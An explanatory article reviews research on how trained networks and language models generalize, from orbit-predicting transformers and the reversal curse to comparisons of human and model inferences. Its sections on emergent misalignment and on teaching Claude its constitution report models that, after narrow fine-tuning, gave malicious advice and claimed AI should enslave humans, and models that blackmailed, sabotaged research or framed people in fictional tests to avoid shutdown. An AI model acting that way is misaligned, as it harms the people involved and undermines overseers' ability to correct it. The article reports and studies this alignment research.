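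Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the network to predict the force on each planet of our solar system, using the true force at 1 percent of the recorded positions. Its predictions for the other positions were poor. They also fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems, and used a program to search for the formula that best described its answers. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, none close to Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), which does not depend on the distance between the sun and the planet.

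The task was feasible, since a very simple learner that received the true masses, positions and velocities directly led the program to Newton's law in all five samples. But the program always returns some formula, and if the network's answers follow no simple law, that formula may depend heavily on the sample. The five strange formulas therefore don't necessarily mean that the network had five laws of gravity.

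### The inductive bias probe

Failing to learn one particular quantity could be bad luck, so Vafa and colleagues developed a more general test called the inductive bias probe. For the orbits it works as follows:

1. Choose the facts that ought to matter, called the state. Here these are the masses, relative positions and relative velocities.
2. Create 100 small sets of examples in which the answer depends only on the state, in a different way in each set.
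3. Fine-tune a separate copy of the network on each set.
4. Have all 100 copies give answers for the same new orbits.
5. For each pair of situations x and x′, calculate how similar the answers are.
6. Do the same for an "oracle", a simple learner that receives the state directly, and compare the results.

If m_D(x) is the answer for x from the copy that learned from set D, the similarity in step 5 is

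I(x, x′) = −(average over D of [m_D(x) − m_D(x′)]²).

The probe measures which situations a network treats as alike, and it doesn't require a single right answer for each new orbit. A learner who thinks in terms of "green" differs from one who thinks in terms of "grue" in the same respect, namely which situations they treat as alike. The orbit network often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for very similar ones.

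The same test on the board game Othello suggests why. Vafa and colleagues trained networks on lists of moves, and the transformer's top prediction for the next move was legal 99.9 percent of the time. On the probe, however, it tended to confuse different boards, especially those with the same legal moves, which it didn't need to tell apart to predict legal moves.

The transformer still learned something useful about the board from pretraining. After further training to predict whether black or white had more pieces, it was correct 95.6 percent of the time, compared with 75.4 percent for the same architecture without pretraining. A low score on the probe therefore doesn't mean that a network has learned nothing about the state.

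Vafa and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment with three large language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave the models a planet's positions and ten values of the force in the prompt, and asked for the remaining values. Most of the answers were poor. But the researchers didn't tell the models that the numbers were forces, so the models had to guess what the numbers represented as well as calculate the missing ones. The researchers also didn't test people on the same task for comparison.

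### Whether fine-tuning destroys the evidence

In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) object that fine-tuning changes the network it is supposed to measure. They left the weights of trained networks unchanged and looked for physical quantities with a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of a network's internal numbers. The correlation between the probe's readings and the true values could exceed 0.90, but after fine-tuning it could fall to about 0.05. When they repeated the orbit experiment, they found that fine-tuning led the network to discard speed and distance and rely on constants such as mass. This fits the formulas Vafa and colleagues found, since three of the five contain a mass but no distance.

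The objection weakens the claim that the orbit network had learned nothing about forces, but it doesn't show that the network would use what it had learned. Vafa and colleagues note that many quantities may be readable from a network's internal numbers, and that a linear probe can't show which of them the network relies on. Their own test is closer to teaching a system a few facts and seeing what it concludes from them. But a teaching method that changed the network less might have produced better conclusions.

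### From Kepler to Newton

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, asked which inductive biases the transformer lacked, and made three changes to find out.

Liu and colleagues first replaced the bins with coordinates as inputs. A network that receives positions as tokens must learn from examples which bins are neighbors. The network that Vafa and colleagues had trained still had only a rough internal map of space, in which a circular orbit appeared as four blurred clouds. Using coordinates caused another problem, because small errors accumulated over a long forecast until the planet fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the past positions during training made the network much better at recovering from its own errors.

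With these two changes, the network predicted orbits well, but it used Kepler's method, apparently fitting an ellipse to as many as 100 past positions and continuing the curve. Linear probes recovered the size and shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998), but the force less accurately (R² of only about 0.9).

The third change was to let the network see only the last two positions. If r(t) is the planet's position at time t, a(t) its acceleration and Δ a short time step, then

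r(t + Δ) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δ) + a(t)·Δ².

The two positions supply every term on the right side of the equation except the acceleration, which is proportional to the force. Two points are also too few to determine an ellipse. In this network, the R² for the force rose to about 0.999 and the R² for the ellipse fell to about 0.9. Changing how much of the past the network received therefore moved it from Kepler's description toward Newton's.

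The network with the longer context made more accurate long forecasts, so engineers choosing between the two by their predictions would have rejected the one that represented forces more precisely. Liu and colleagues chose a context of two positions because they already knew they were looking for Newton's equations, which need only two. Their task was also easier because the sun had the same mass in every system. Their evidence comes from linear probes, so it doesn't establish that the network would correctly extend a few examples of forces to new planets.

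Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, added physics in other ways. When they trained a similar network to report each planet's angular momentum as well as its next position, its forecasts improved, even though the forecasts didn't use those reports. But across their experiments, networks that reported a physical quantity more accurately didn't always make better long forecasts. Design choices can change how a network generalizes in ways that engineers can't always predict.

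### From networks to people

Experiments like these can reveal some mismatches with people without testing anyone. If two copies of a network disagree on 20 percent of a set of questions, at most one copy can match a given person on each of those questions, so their average rate of mismatch with that person is at least 10 percent. But the experiments can't put an upper limit on the mismatch, because the copies may agree with one another and all differ from people, as the copies of BERT did about the senators and the managers.

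Differences between copies trained on the same data also limit what anyone can conclude from testing a single copy. D'Amour and colleagues recommend treating the result of a test on unusual cases as a fact about one trained model, not about its design. A company that retrains a model on the same data can't assume that the new copy will handle such cases as the old one did, even if both score the same on the standard test.

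The implications for large language models are less clear because, unlike a network that has seen only coordinates, they have learned from text that records people's inferences. Nobody has published a comparison of many copies of a leading model that differ only in their random seeds, so it is unclear how much such copies would disagree about cases unlike anything in the text. Even if they all agreed, researchers would still have to ask people the same questions to find out whether people draw the same inferences.

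## Experiments that teach trained models new facts

Language models are trained on text containing millions of conclusions that people drew, so they might draw inferences from a new fact much better than a network trained only on planetary positions. To test this, researchers teach a trained model a fact that can't have been in its training text, then ask it questions whose answers follow from that fact. They usually invent the fact, because a real fact's consequences may already be in the training text.

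Models trained on new facts often surprise researchers. Some repeat a new fact perfectly but fail to draw a conclusion from it that looks trivial. Others, after training on a narrow topic, write differently about subjects that the training didn't cover.

### Facts that work in one direction

In 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues described a failure they called the reversal curse. They fine-tuned language models on sentences about made-up celebrities, such as one identifying Daphne Barrington as the director of "A Journey Through Time". The models couldn't supply the name when given the description. Similarly, a model that had learned who a man's mother was couldn't name her son.

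Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, repeated the celebrity experiment with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. They fine-tuned one copy on the sentences and gave another copy the same sentences in its prompt. For each description, they checked which of four names the model assigned the highest probability. The model was nearly always right with the sentences in its prompt but nearly always wrong after fine-tuning, even though random guessing would have been right a quarter of the time.

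The score fell below chance because of how the training data were arranged. For some celebrities, the data also included sentences that ended with the name. Fine-tuning on these sentences made the model tend to produce those names regardless of the description. The near-zero score therefore reflects this bias as well as a failure to reverse facts.

Lampinen and colleagues also tested made-up words, which could not have appeared in the model's pretraining data. For example, a model given "femp are more dangerous than glon" should conclude that glon are less dangerous than femp. Putting the facts in the prompt still worked better than fine-tuning, but by a smaller margin, possibly because nonsense words make it harder for the model to reason over a long prompt.

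Another test used statements such as "all glon are yomp" and "all troff are glon", which together imply that all troff are yomp. The model did better than chance after fine-tuning on 69 examples of this kind, but it did much better when the examples were in its prompt. The fine-tuned model may have relied partly on association. A model that has often seen X followed by Y, and Y followed by Z, becomes more likely to write Z after X. The result is correct for some statements with "all" but not for most statements with "some".

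### New facts that fit with others

The facts people learn usually connect to other things they know. To imitate this, Lampinen and colleagues took 110 real categories of animals and objects, with their properties, and replaced the words with invented ones. Dogs became "gruds", mammals became "abmes" and "warm-blooded" became "rony". They then wrote 2,200 short articles about the renamed categories.

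Fine-tuning on the articles did produce some correct reversals. If one article mentions that birds include eagles and another that eagles have wings, a model can use the wings to infer that eagles are birds. The isolated sentences about celebrities contained no such clue, so tests using them probably exaggerate how often the reversal curse matters in practice. Putting the articles in the prompt still worked better overall. Neither method worked well when the only fact the articles gave about a category was which larger category it belonged to, and the model had to infer the rest.

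The researchers also found a remedy. They put the training text in the model's prompt, had the model write rephrasings, reversals and other consequences of it, and added these to the fine-tuning data. A model trained on the expanded data did about as well as one with the original text in its prompt, and in many cases better. All the added sentences followed from the original text, so the model trained on that text alone had been given the information it needed but had not drawn the conclusions. The remedy covers only conclusions written down in advance, though, and nobody can list every conclusion a future question might require.

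Lampinen and colleagues tested only one model, which is now old. They expected other models to show the same pattern because other researchers had observed both the failure after fine-tuning and the success with prompts in several models.

### Reasoning before answering

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer. Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, tested whether this helps a model use facts stored in its weights. They fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on invented facts, then used examples of reasoning and reinforcement learning to train it to write out relevant facts from memory before answering.

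On questions that required combining two facts, the model did about as well as one that had all the training text in its prompt. Once it has written "gruds are abmes" and "abmes are rony", both facts are in the text it is working from, so combining them is easy. The skill also carried over to a second invented world, where the model had never practiced reasoning. Adding consequences to the training data for the first world did not help in the second.

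Pure reversals remained difficult. In one successful case, the model had to name the record-breaking free-diver who swam with the mythical Kraken. It recalled an architect, a hoverboard racer, a novelist and many others, and rejected each because the description didn't match. Each time it went from name to description, the direction it had learned, so it found the answer without a reversal.

This method works only if the model produces the right name and recalls the description correctly, and it often did neither. The researchers had helped by training it to produce random names from the list of 120 celebrities. A model can feasibly go through a list that short, but its training data covers far more people than it could check one by one. The trained model's accuracy on these questions stayed well below that of a model with the sentences in its prompt.

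### Why two known facts may not combine

Suppose a model has learned that Vera's dentist is Karl and that Karl's brother is Leo. The model may fail to name the brother of Vera's dentist if it has to answer immediately, even though it can state both facts. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, looked for the cause in a small eight-layer transformer. They trained it from scratch on symbolic facts, so they knew exactly what it had seen.

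The network learned every fact individually but practiced combined questions on only some of them. It later answered new combined questions correctly if the second fact, here the one about Karl's brother, had also been the second step in practice questions. If the network had seen that fact only by itself, accuracy stayed near chance however long it trained. With enough training, it no longer mattered whether the first fact had appeared in practice questions.

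The order of the layers explains this. For the combined question, the lower layers identify the dentist as Karl, and the upper layers then have to retrieve Karl's brother. But when the network learned "Karl's brother is Leo" by itself, the lower layers retrieved Leo and the upper layers only had to turn that result into an output. The upper layers never stored the fact, so the network could output it but couldn't use it to answer the combined question.

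Several tests support this explanation. For single facts, a linear map could reproduce almost everything the network did between the fifth layer and the last, as expected if the upper layers only convert an answer that the lower layers have found. The linear map worked much less well for combined questions. Zhang and colleagues then trained the upper layers directly on the facts they lacked, without using any combined questions, and accuracy on the failing questions rose substantially. Accuracy also rose when the upper four layers shared their weights with the lower four, which let the network use the same knowledge in both steps.

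*Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (Wang and Sun, 2025) gives a related explanation for the reversal curse. A transformer's lower layers represent names in its input, and its upper layers represent names it is about to output. Nothing in its design ensures that it connects the two representations of the same person. When Wang and Sun replaced names with a single fixed embedding for each person, ordinary transformers learned to reverse facts. The models were trained on many facts in both directions, then tested on reversing others that had appeared in only one. Their mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the correct answer always comes first, was between 0.81 and 0.98.

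Wang and Sun also propose that learning about one person interferes with what a network has learned about another. Let a and b be the representations of two people, and let α and β be the patterns of activity in the layer that produces them. If L is the training error and η the size of a training step, one step changes a by

Δa = −η‖α‖² · ∂L/∂a − η(α·β) · ∂L/∂b.

The first term is the correction for a. The second is a correction for b, which also changes a whenever α and β overlap. Similar names tend to produce overlapping patterns, so training the network on a fact about one Tom Smith can distort what it has learned about another.

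These explanations come from small networks, and large models may work differently. If the explanations also apply to large models, asking a model to state a fact is a poor test of whether it can use the fact, because the model may be able to recall the fact for one kind of question but not another.

### A narrow lesson with wide effects

Models can also learn far more from fine-tuning than researchers intended. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on programming requests answered with insecure code and no warning about the flaws. The model learned to write insecure code, but in conversations unrelated to programming it also began to give malicious advice and to claim that AI should enslave humans.

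In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o was trained on 6,000 examples and then gave misaligned answers to 20 percent of a selected set of questions unrelated to its training, compared with 0 percent before. The rate was about 50 percent for the newer GPT-4.1, while weaker models hardly showed the effect.

The researchers also trained models on three other sets of examples, none of which produced similar misalignment. One contained secure code, and another taught the model to comply with harmful requests. The third contained the same insecure code, but the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class on computer security.

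The version with the teacher is the most informative because the code was identical and only the apparent motive differed. Someone who hides flaws in another person's program probably means harm, unlike someone who writes flawed code for a class. Betley and colleagues suggest that the model responded to the intent behind the answers as well as their content.

If the model inferred that the programmer was malicious, it drew the same conclusion a person would after reading thousands of these exchanges. But the person would not usually become malicious as a result. Fine-tuning makes it hard to separate inferring malice from adopting it, because the examples show what the author is like and also train the model to write like that author. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that the model misunderstood anything, and better evidence that knowing the subject of the examples isn't enough for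 engineers to predict what a model will learn from them.

Models sometimes learn traits from examples in which a human reader could notice no sign of them. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) found that a model could become misaligned by training on lists of numbers that a misaligned model had generated, even after a filter had removed numbers with bad associations.

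### Two hundred economics answers

Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, used training data that few reviewers would object to, unlike the insecure code, which was harmful in itself. They had a language model answer 200 economics questions in dry academic prose, once each with a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced approach. The answers were factually defensible and didn't mention parties or politicians. The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4.1 on each set of answers.

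They then asked each copy about other subjects, such as criminal justice and the environment, and had another model rate the answers on a political scale from 0 (right) to 1 (left). On average, the copy trained on right-leaning economics scored 0.186 further right than the original model, and the copy trained on left-leaning economics scored 0.168 further left. Answers to neutral questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious, barely changed. Training on the balanced answers also moved the model somewhat to the right.

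Some of the effects look more like word association than politics. The original model chose "right", "clockwise" or a similar option 47 percent of the time when asked to choose between physical directions, such as which way to turn at a fork or stir a pot. The rate was 54 percent after training on right-leaning economics and 42 percent after training on left-leaning economics, whereas a person's economic views would be unlikely to affect such choices.

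The models also became more willing to express extreme views. After right-leaning training, the model's average extremity score rose from 0.09 to 0.28 on questions designed to draw out hard-right views, and from 0.11 to 0.31 on questions designed to draw out hard-left views. A simple move to the right would not explain both increases. In slides about the study, Graham and colleagues write that the models seem to adopt particular personas, and that the mechanism is still unknown.

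The main result doesn't depend on which model rated the answers, since three other models, two of them from other companies, gave very similar scores. But the shifts were only 0.04 to the right and 0.09 to the left in Gemma-3, a smaller model. When the researchers mixed the economics answers with an equal amount of ordinary training data, the leftward shift fell by about half but remained in all ten subject areas they tested, while the rightward shift remained in only two. The researchers chose the subjects by hand, so they could have missed changes in others.

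Another of their experiments changed the wording of the training text but not the facts. They wrote accurate answers to 100 questions about food safety, then rewrote them in the style of a wellness magazine. Training on the magazine version raised a model's credulity about health by 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1, while training on the plain version produced no such increase. The magazine-trained model's score for objecting when users described dangerous delusions also fell, from 0.74 to 0.58. The difference between the two models therefore came from the style.

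Human readers also use style and opinions to guess what else an author believes. In the text that models learn from, certain views on taxes often appear with certain views on prisons, so a model that infers one from the other has learned something true about people. Nobody asked human readers of the 200 answers to guess the author's other views, so it isn't known how closely the model's guesses would match theirs.

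### Weights and prompts

Lampinen and colleagues found that a model draws more of the valid conclusions from facts when they are in its prompt than when it has been trained on them. Unintended effects, however, are weaker or absent when the examples are in the prompt. Betley and colleagues report in conference slides that they could not reproduce emergent misalignment by putting examples in the prompt. When Graham and colleagues put five of the economics answers in the prompt, the original model shifted nearly as much as the fine-tuned ones on new economics questions. It shifted less on other subjects, and with the right-leaning answers it mostly shifted very little.

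The same examples can lead the same model to different conclusions depending on whether it sees them in a prompt or is fine-tuned on them. In-context learning and fine-tuning have different inductive biases, and on this evidence the bias of in-context learning is closer to what people expect. Graham and colleagues propose using a prompt to preview the effects of fine-tuning before running it, but they found that fine-tuning sometimes caused large shifts where the prompt had caused none.

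### Facts implanted through documents

Researchers can also implant a fact by having a language model write thousands of documents that treat it as true, then training another model on them as if they were ordinary pretraining text. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used this method at Anthropic to try to teach its Claude models the contents of their constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave and why.

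Models learned the constitution better from the documents than from conversations with the same content, as Slocum and colleagues had found for other facts. Kutasov and colleagues think this is because a model gets most of its knowledge from documents and learns from conversations mainly how to use it. A model trained on conversations in which an assistant states unfamiliar facts may learn the facts, or it may learn that the assistant makes things up when asked about that subject, since either would be consistent with the examples.

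Implanted knowledge also changes what a model learns later. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about different specifications of how an AI should behave, then gave them identical fine-tuning. Two models could learn different values from the same examples, depending on which documents they had been trained on first. This resembles the case of Ruth and Omar, who drew opposite conclusions from the same emeralds. In this experiment, the researchers chose the background knowledge, so a developer who knows what background a lesson requires can try to supply it beforehand.

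### Teaching the reasons

Kutasov and colleagues also compared ways of teaching good conduct. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime to achieve a goal or avoid being shut down. It did so 22 percent of the time on average.

The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant in a very similar situation behaved well, which reduced the rate only to 15 percent. When the assistant also discussed its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 percent. The most efficient examples showed a user, rather than the AI, facing a dilemma and an assistant giving careful advice. About 3 million tokens of this advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of the fictional situations, bringing the rate to around 1 percent. The model trained on advice also did better in a broader automated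 audit of its behavior.

One explanation is that an example of good conduct fits many rules. An assistant that declines to blackmail an engineer might be following a rule about blackmail, about engineers, or about stories in which someone plans to shut down an AI. A stated reason rules out most of these rules. But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of stating reasons, because the best examples were also better in other ways. A model had rewritten their advice to fit the constitution more closely, and without that step the rate was 19 percent.

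In another set of experiments, training models on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs reduced their rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent. Models that remembered the constitution better also tended to behave better, so they had done more than memorize it. But the models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think. Like the models that couldn't produce a name from a description, they did not fully connect two ways of referring to the same thing.

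Lindsey, at the same company, was less encouraging in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts.

The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues tried many sets of examples and highlighted the ones that carried over best, whereas Lindsey was describing what often happens. Kutasov and colleagues also report a clear case of narrow learning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on situations resembling the blackmail test and almost never blackmailed anyone in it, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than later models did. They acknowledge that they don't fully understand why their methods work, which limits how well they can predict the results in new settings. For now, developers find out whether a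 lesson carries over by testing the model after training.

### The missing human control group

None of these studies reports teaching people the same facts, so their claims about what a person would infer are mostly assumptions. Wang and Sun, for example, write that people seamlessly connect "the city that held the 2024 Summer Olympics" with the center of the French Revolution, but they didn't test people on newly learned facts.

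Human recall also works better in one direction. Most people recite the alphabet much faster forward than backward, and a student who has practiced translating French words into English may struggle to produce the French. Someone who had memorized a list of 120 celebrities and their achievements might well fail to name the free-diver and run through the names as the model did. But Lampinen and colleagues offered four names to choose from, and a person who had learned the list would probably recognize the right one.

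A fair comparison would also have to give the model and the person the same access to the text. A model with the text in its prompt is like a student with the book open, while a fine-tuned model is like a student answering from memory. People also infer more when they can see the text, because they can reread a sentence and look for connections. Comparing a fine-tuned model with a person who can see the text would therefore exaggerate the difference between them.

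In ordinary use, a model usually gets new facts from the prompt, and models draw conclusions best from facts given there. But the background knowledge needed to interpret those facts is mostly in the weights. Suppose a user planning a trip to the hospital mentions an accident on the highway. If the model learned from articles about the hospital that this highway is the only road there, it may recall that fact when asked about the hospital but not when someone mentions the highway.

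## People and models given the same questions

The fine-tuning studies lacked a human comparison, but several research groups have given people and language models the same questions. The results depend on the kind of question and, because people disagree with one another, on what counts as the human answer.

### Rating everyday inferences

The highway accident example comes from a direct comparison of everyday inferences by people and models. Kamath and colleagues took 105 situations from an older test of common sense and paired each with two possible effects, which gave 210 inferences. One situation is a drought, and its possible effects are that the crops died and, less plausibly, that the water became contaminated.

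The researchers recruited 328 native English speakers in Britain, the United States and Canada, who rated how likely an effect was on a slider from 0 to 100. After discarding the answers of inattentive participants, the researchers had 25 to 30 ratings for each inference. Eight models from 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, then rated every inference 30 times. All eight write out their reasoning before they answer. People and models had the same guide to the scale, on which 50 means an even chance, 66 to 84 means "likely" and 100 means certain.

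One practice question asked participants to rate how likely it was that the sidewalk was not fully dry early in the morning, given that it had rained heavily the night before. Hot, dry weather could have dried it by then, so the effect isn't certain. But such weather would be unusual after heavy rain, so the effect is at least likely. The researchers accepted any rating from 66 to 99 and asked participants who gave a lower one to try again.

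The main questions had no right answers. In one, a bicycle has a flat tire and the possible effect is that the owner pumped air into it. The model Kimi K2 reasoned that this was the most common response, but that the owner might also replace the tire, take it to a shop or do nothing. The researchers read 100 samples of the models' reasoning and found that 90 included alternatives like these.

People and models largely agreed about effects that people found very likely or very unlikely, but agreed much less about those in between. People often gave ratings near the middle of the scale, but the models rarely did. The models' answers also varied much less than people's. On each of the 210 inferences, Gemini 3's 30 answers were closer together than the answers of 25 to 30 people.

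To find out how well people match other people, the researchers gave 30 of the inferences to 30 new participants. The new average ratings correlated at 0.98 with the original ones. The two groups agreed about equally well across the whole scale, including the middle, and their answers varied by similar amounts. Since the new group reproduced the disagreement among the original participants, that disagreement was not just carelessness.

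Kamath and colleagues tried several ways to make the models' answers more like people's. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes output more random, often led the models to produce endless strings of random tokens before their answers varied as much as people's. Asking a model to answer as a barista in Ottawa or a taxi driver in Birmingham had little effect, and more reasoning did not significantly change its median ratings. Pooling the answers of all eight models brought them closer to the human ratings, but the ratings from a second group of people were closer still.

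### One model and thirty people

The measure that Kamath and colleagues used to compare ratings is the Wasserstein distance, the average distance the ratings in one set would have to move to become the other set. Suppose four people answer 40, 60, 70 and 90, and a model answers 85 four times. The distance is

(45 + 25 + 15 + 5) / 4 = 22.5 points.

A model that answered 65 every time, which is the people's median, would still be 15 points away, only because its answers don't vary.

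One person who answered the same question 30 times would probably give similar answers each time, as the models did, and this low variation would also put that person's answers far from the group's. The study compared one group of people with another, but didn't measure how much a single person's answers vary. The models' low variation is therefore good evidence that a single model can't represent a population in a survey, but weak evidence that a model draws different inferences than an individual listener does.

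The models' lack of middle ratings is better evidence, because individual people did give them. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) also found that models gave more extreme answers than people. GPT-4o and Claude estimated higher probabilities than human participants, and Claude gave the same rating every time on some questions.

The number a model states may also differ from the belief that guides its behavior. A model could rate the likelihood of worse traffic at 90 and still allow only the usual time when it plans a trip. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge doubts about whether such numbers are faithful, but internal probabilities are unavailable for most leading models. People's statements can also differ from their behavior, as when someone puts the chance of rain at 70 percent and leaves the umbrella at home. People who give a system instructions depend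 on how it acts on its inferences, which these ratings don't measure.

### From flies to bees

Psychologists have long studied property induction, which is how people extend a property from one category to another. Participants learn, for example, that robins have sesamoid bones, and then judge whether sparrows have them too. Most people don't know the answer, so they infer it from what they know about birds.

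Han, Ransom and colleagues (2023), in *Inductive reasoning in humans and large language models*, showed people and OpenAI's GPT-4 pairs of such arguments and asked which was stronger. GPT-4's answers followed most of the same patterns as people's. Both treated similar animals as more likely to share a property, for instance, and usually treated a conclusion as stronger when it had an additional example to support it.

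GPT-4 failed to reproduce premise non-monotonicity, an exception in which an additional fact weakens a conclusion instead of strengthening it. If flies have some property, bees may well have it too, since both are insects. If flies and orangutans both have it, people tend to be less sure about bees, because the property no longer seems specific to insects. GPT-4 strongly preferred the argument that included orangutans, and often explained that more examples make a conclusion stronger.

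A formula that Osherson and colleagues proposed in 1990 reproduces the human pattern:

strength = α × similarity + (1 − α) × coverage.

Similarity here is how much the conclusion resembles the closest premise. Coverage is how much, on average, the members of a category resemble their closest premise, where the category is the smallest one that includes every animal in the argument. The weight α is between 0 and 1.

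Suppose α is 0.5, the similarity of flies to bees is 0.8, and the coverage of insects by flies is 0.6. The argument's strength is then 0.7. Adding the orangutan leaves the similarity at 0.8, because the fly is still the closest premise to the bee. But the smallest category is now all animals, including fish and snakes, which resemble neither premise. If coverage falls to 0.3, the strength falls to 0.55.

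Another explanation is that people assume a speaker chooses facts to be helpful. Someone who wanted to inform them about bees would have little reason to mention an orangutan. Han and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have accounted for how the speaker chose the facts. This would be a serious weakness in a system that takes instructions, because listeners infer a great deal from what a speaker mentions. But GPT-4 did fairly well on a related form of the problem, usually treating a fact about crows and peacocks as better evidence about all birds than the same fact about crows, peacocks and rabbits.

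GPT-4 is now several generations old, and no one seems to have published a repeat of this test with the leading models of 2025 or 2026. *Latent Taxonomies* (Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues, 2026) examined how smaller models, with 70 million to 7 billion weights, acquire property induction. The researchers mixed sentences about eight invented things into the models' pretraining text. The names and properties were nonsense words, and only the pattern of shared properties showed which things belonged together.

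After a model learned that one member of a category had a new property, it gave another member a higher probability of having that property than of having properties learned from other categories. This difference disappeared when the researchers removed the shared properties from the text. Predicting text can therefore be enough to produce this kind of inference.

Larger models showed a weaker effect when the amount of data stayed the same. Sobotka and colleagues suspect that these models memorized individual facts instead of using the categories. The researchers measured success against categories they had designed, so the experiment doesn't show how closely the strength of the models' inferences matches people's.

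### What people add to "if"

People also infer more from an ordinary "if" than formal logic allows. "If you mow the lawn, I'll give you $50" usually implies that you won't get the money if you don't mow. In formal logic, "if p, then q" is false only when p is true and q is false, so nothing follows about the money if you don't mow. "If you're hungry, there's pizza in the oven" has the same grammar, but the pizza is there whether you are hungry or not. Listeners tell the two sentences apart by using what they know about payment and food.

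Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested both kinds of sentence on 313 speakers of Catalan, English, Italian or Spanish and on 25 models. In one story, Mary has said Paul will get €50 if he mows the lawn, and he hasn't mowed it. The question is whether, based on what Mary says, Paul got the money. People gave the expected answer, "no", to more than 88 percent of questions like this. In another story, John isn't hungry, and the question is whether there is pizza in the oven. Here people gave the expected answer, "yes", 57 percent of the time.

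Twelve of the models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, mostly followed formal logic and did poorly on these questions. Eight others treated every "if" as "only if". One of these, Llama 3.3, gave the expected answer to 97 percent of questions like the one about the lawn, but only 17 percent of those like the one about the pizza. People often changed their interpretation to suit the situation, but neither group of models did. Models trained for reasoning did no better than the rest, and the results were similar in all four languages.

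The study may exaggerate the difference between people and models. Mary's sentence doesn't strictly settle whether Paul got €50, so "nobody can tell" is a defensible answer. Morosi and colleagues sorted people's answers into true, false and undetermined, but models' answers only into true and false, so it is unclear how they scored model answers that were neither.

People also don't always give the expected answer. The score measures agreement with a linguistic theory about what such sentences convey, so a model that said "yes" to every question about the pizza would score 100 percent but disagree with about two in five participants.

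### Similar scores, different strengths

*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) describes a game with four buttons that both people and models played. One button shows red 90 percent of the time, and the other three show red or green equally often. A player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds and then has to identify the 90 percent button. Up to three buttons are blocked in any round.

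If each button is equally likely to be the unusual one at the start, Bayes's rule determines how likely each is after any series of presses. Suppose the first press is on button A and shows red. The probability that A is the unusual button rises from 0.25 to

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 0.375.

If it shows green, the probability falls to 0.1/1.6, or about 0.06. One green result is therefore much stronger evidence against A than one red result is for it. The best strategy is to press the most probable available button each time and name the most probable one at the end. It succeeds in 67.8 percent of games. The 46 people who each completed 100 games succeeded about 61 percent of the time, and the best models did about as well.

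Guiomar and colleagues then measured how far people and models fell short of the best strategy by pressing the wrong buttons, and how far by drawing the wrong conclusion from what they had seen. People lost 1.5 percentage points from their choice of buttons and 5.8 from their conclusions. Models that reasoned at length lost an average of 5.1 points from their choice of buttons and 2.9 from their conclusions, so they were worse than people at gathering evidence but better at interpreting it. Part of the difference may come from the setup, because the people's screen didn't allow them to press a blocked button, while models sometimes wasted a turn on one.

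The game records what players choose, so it avoids the problem of stated numbers. Its results also show that a more accurate model can be less like people. Models that reasoned at length drew better conclusions from the evidence than people did, so they would sometimes disagree with a person who had seen the same presses. Most users would welcome that disagreement in a game with a right answer. Because the rules supply nearly everything a player needs to know, the game provides little evidence about inferences that depend on unstated background knowledge.

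Similar scores can come from different processes in language tasks too. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026) describes an experiment in which people and models rated how natural sentences sounded. The correlation between a model's ratings and people's was as high as 0.89. But showing a picture before the sentence pushed a model's ratings toward the middle of the scale and hardly affected people's.

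### Where people and models find questions hard

The questions that are hard for people can also differ from those that are hard for models. Kelly and colleagues found that even the best models were less reliable across close variants of easy questions. They also sorted those questions by the skill required and compared the models' results with people's.

People did worst on mathematics, logic and language, and best on questions about pictures. The models did best on mathematics and worst on pictures, where they miscounted objects or misjudged positions. Across 19 narrower types of question, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. The models were no better at questions that all four human participants had solved than at those only three had solved.

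A user who goes by how easy a task feels would therefore predict a model's failures poorly, at least on questions like these. The researchers selected questions that some model had already gotten wrong, so the reversal may be weaker in ordinary use. The human and model figures also come from partly different sets of questions.

Some mistakes look similar in people and models. In 8 percent of the wrong answers, a model accepted a false premise or solved the well-known version of a riddle even though the researchers had changed an important detail. Three of the four people who answered a question about an event that never happened also accepted the premise and named a real treaty.

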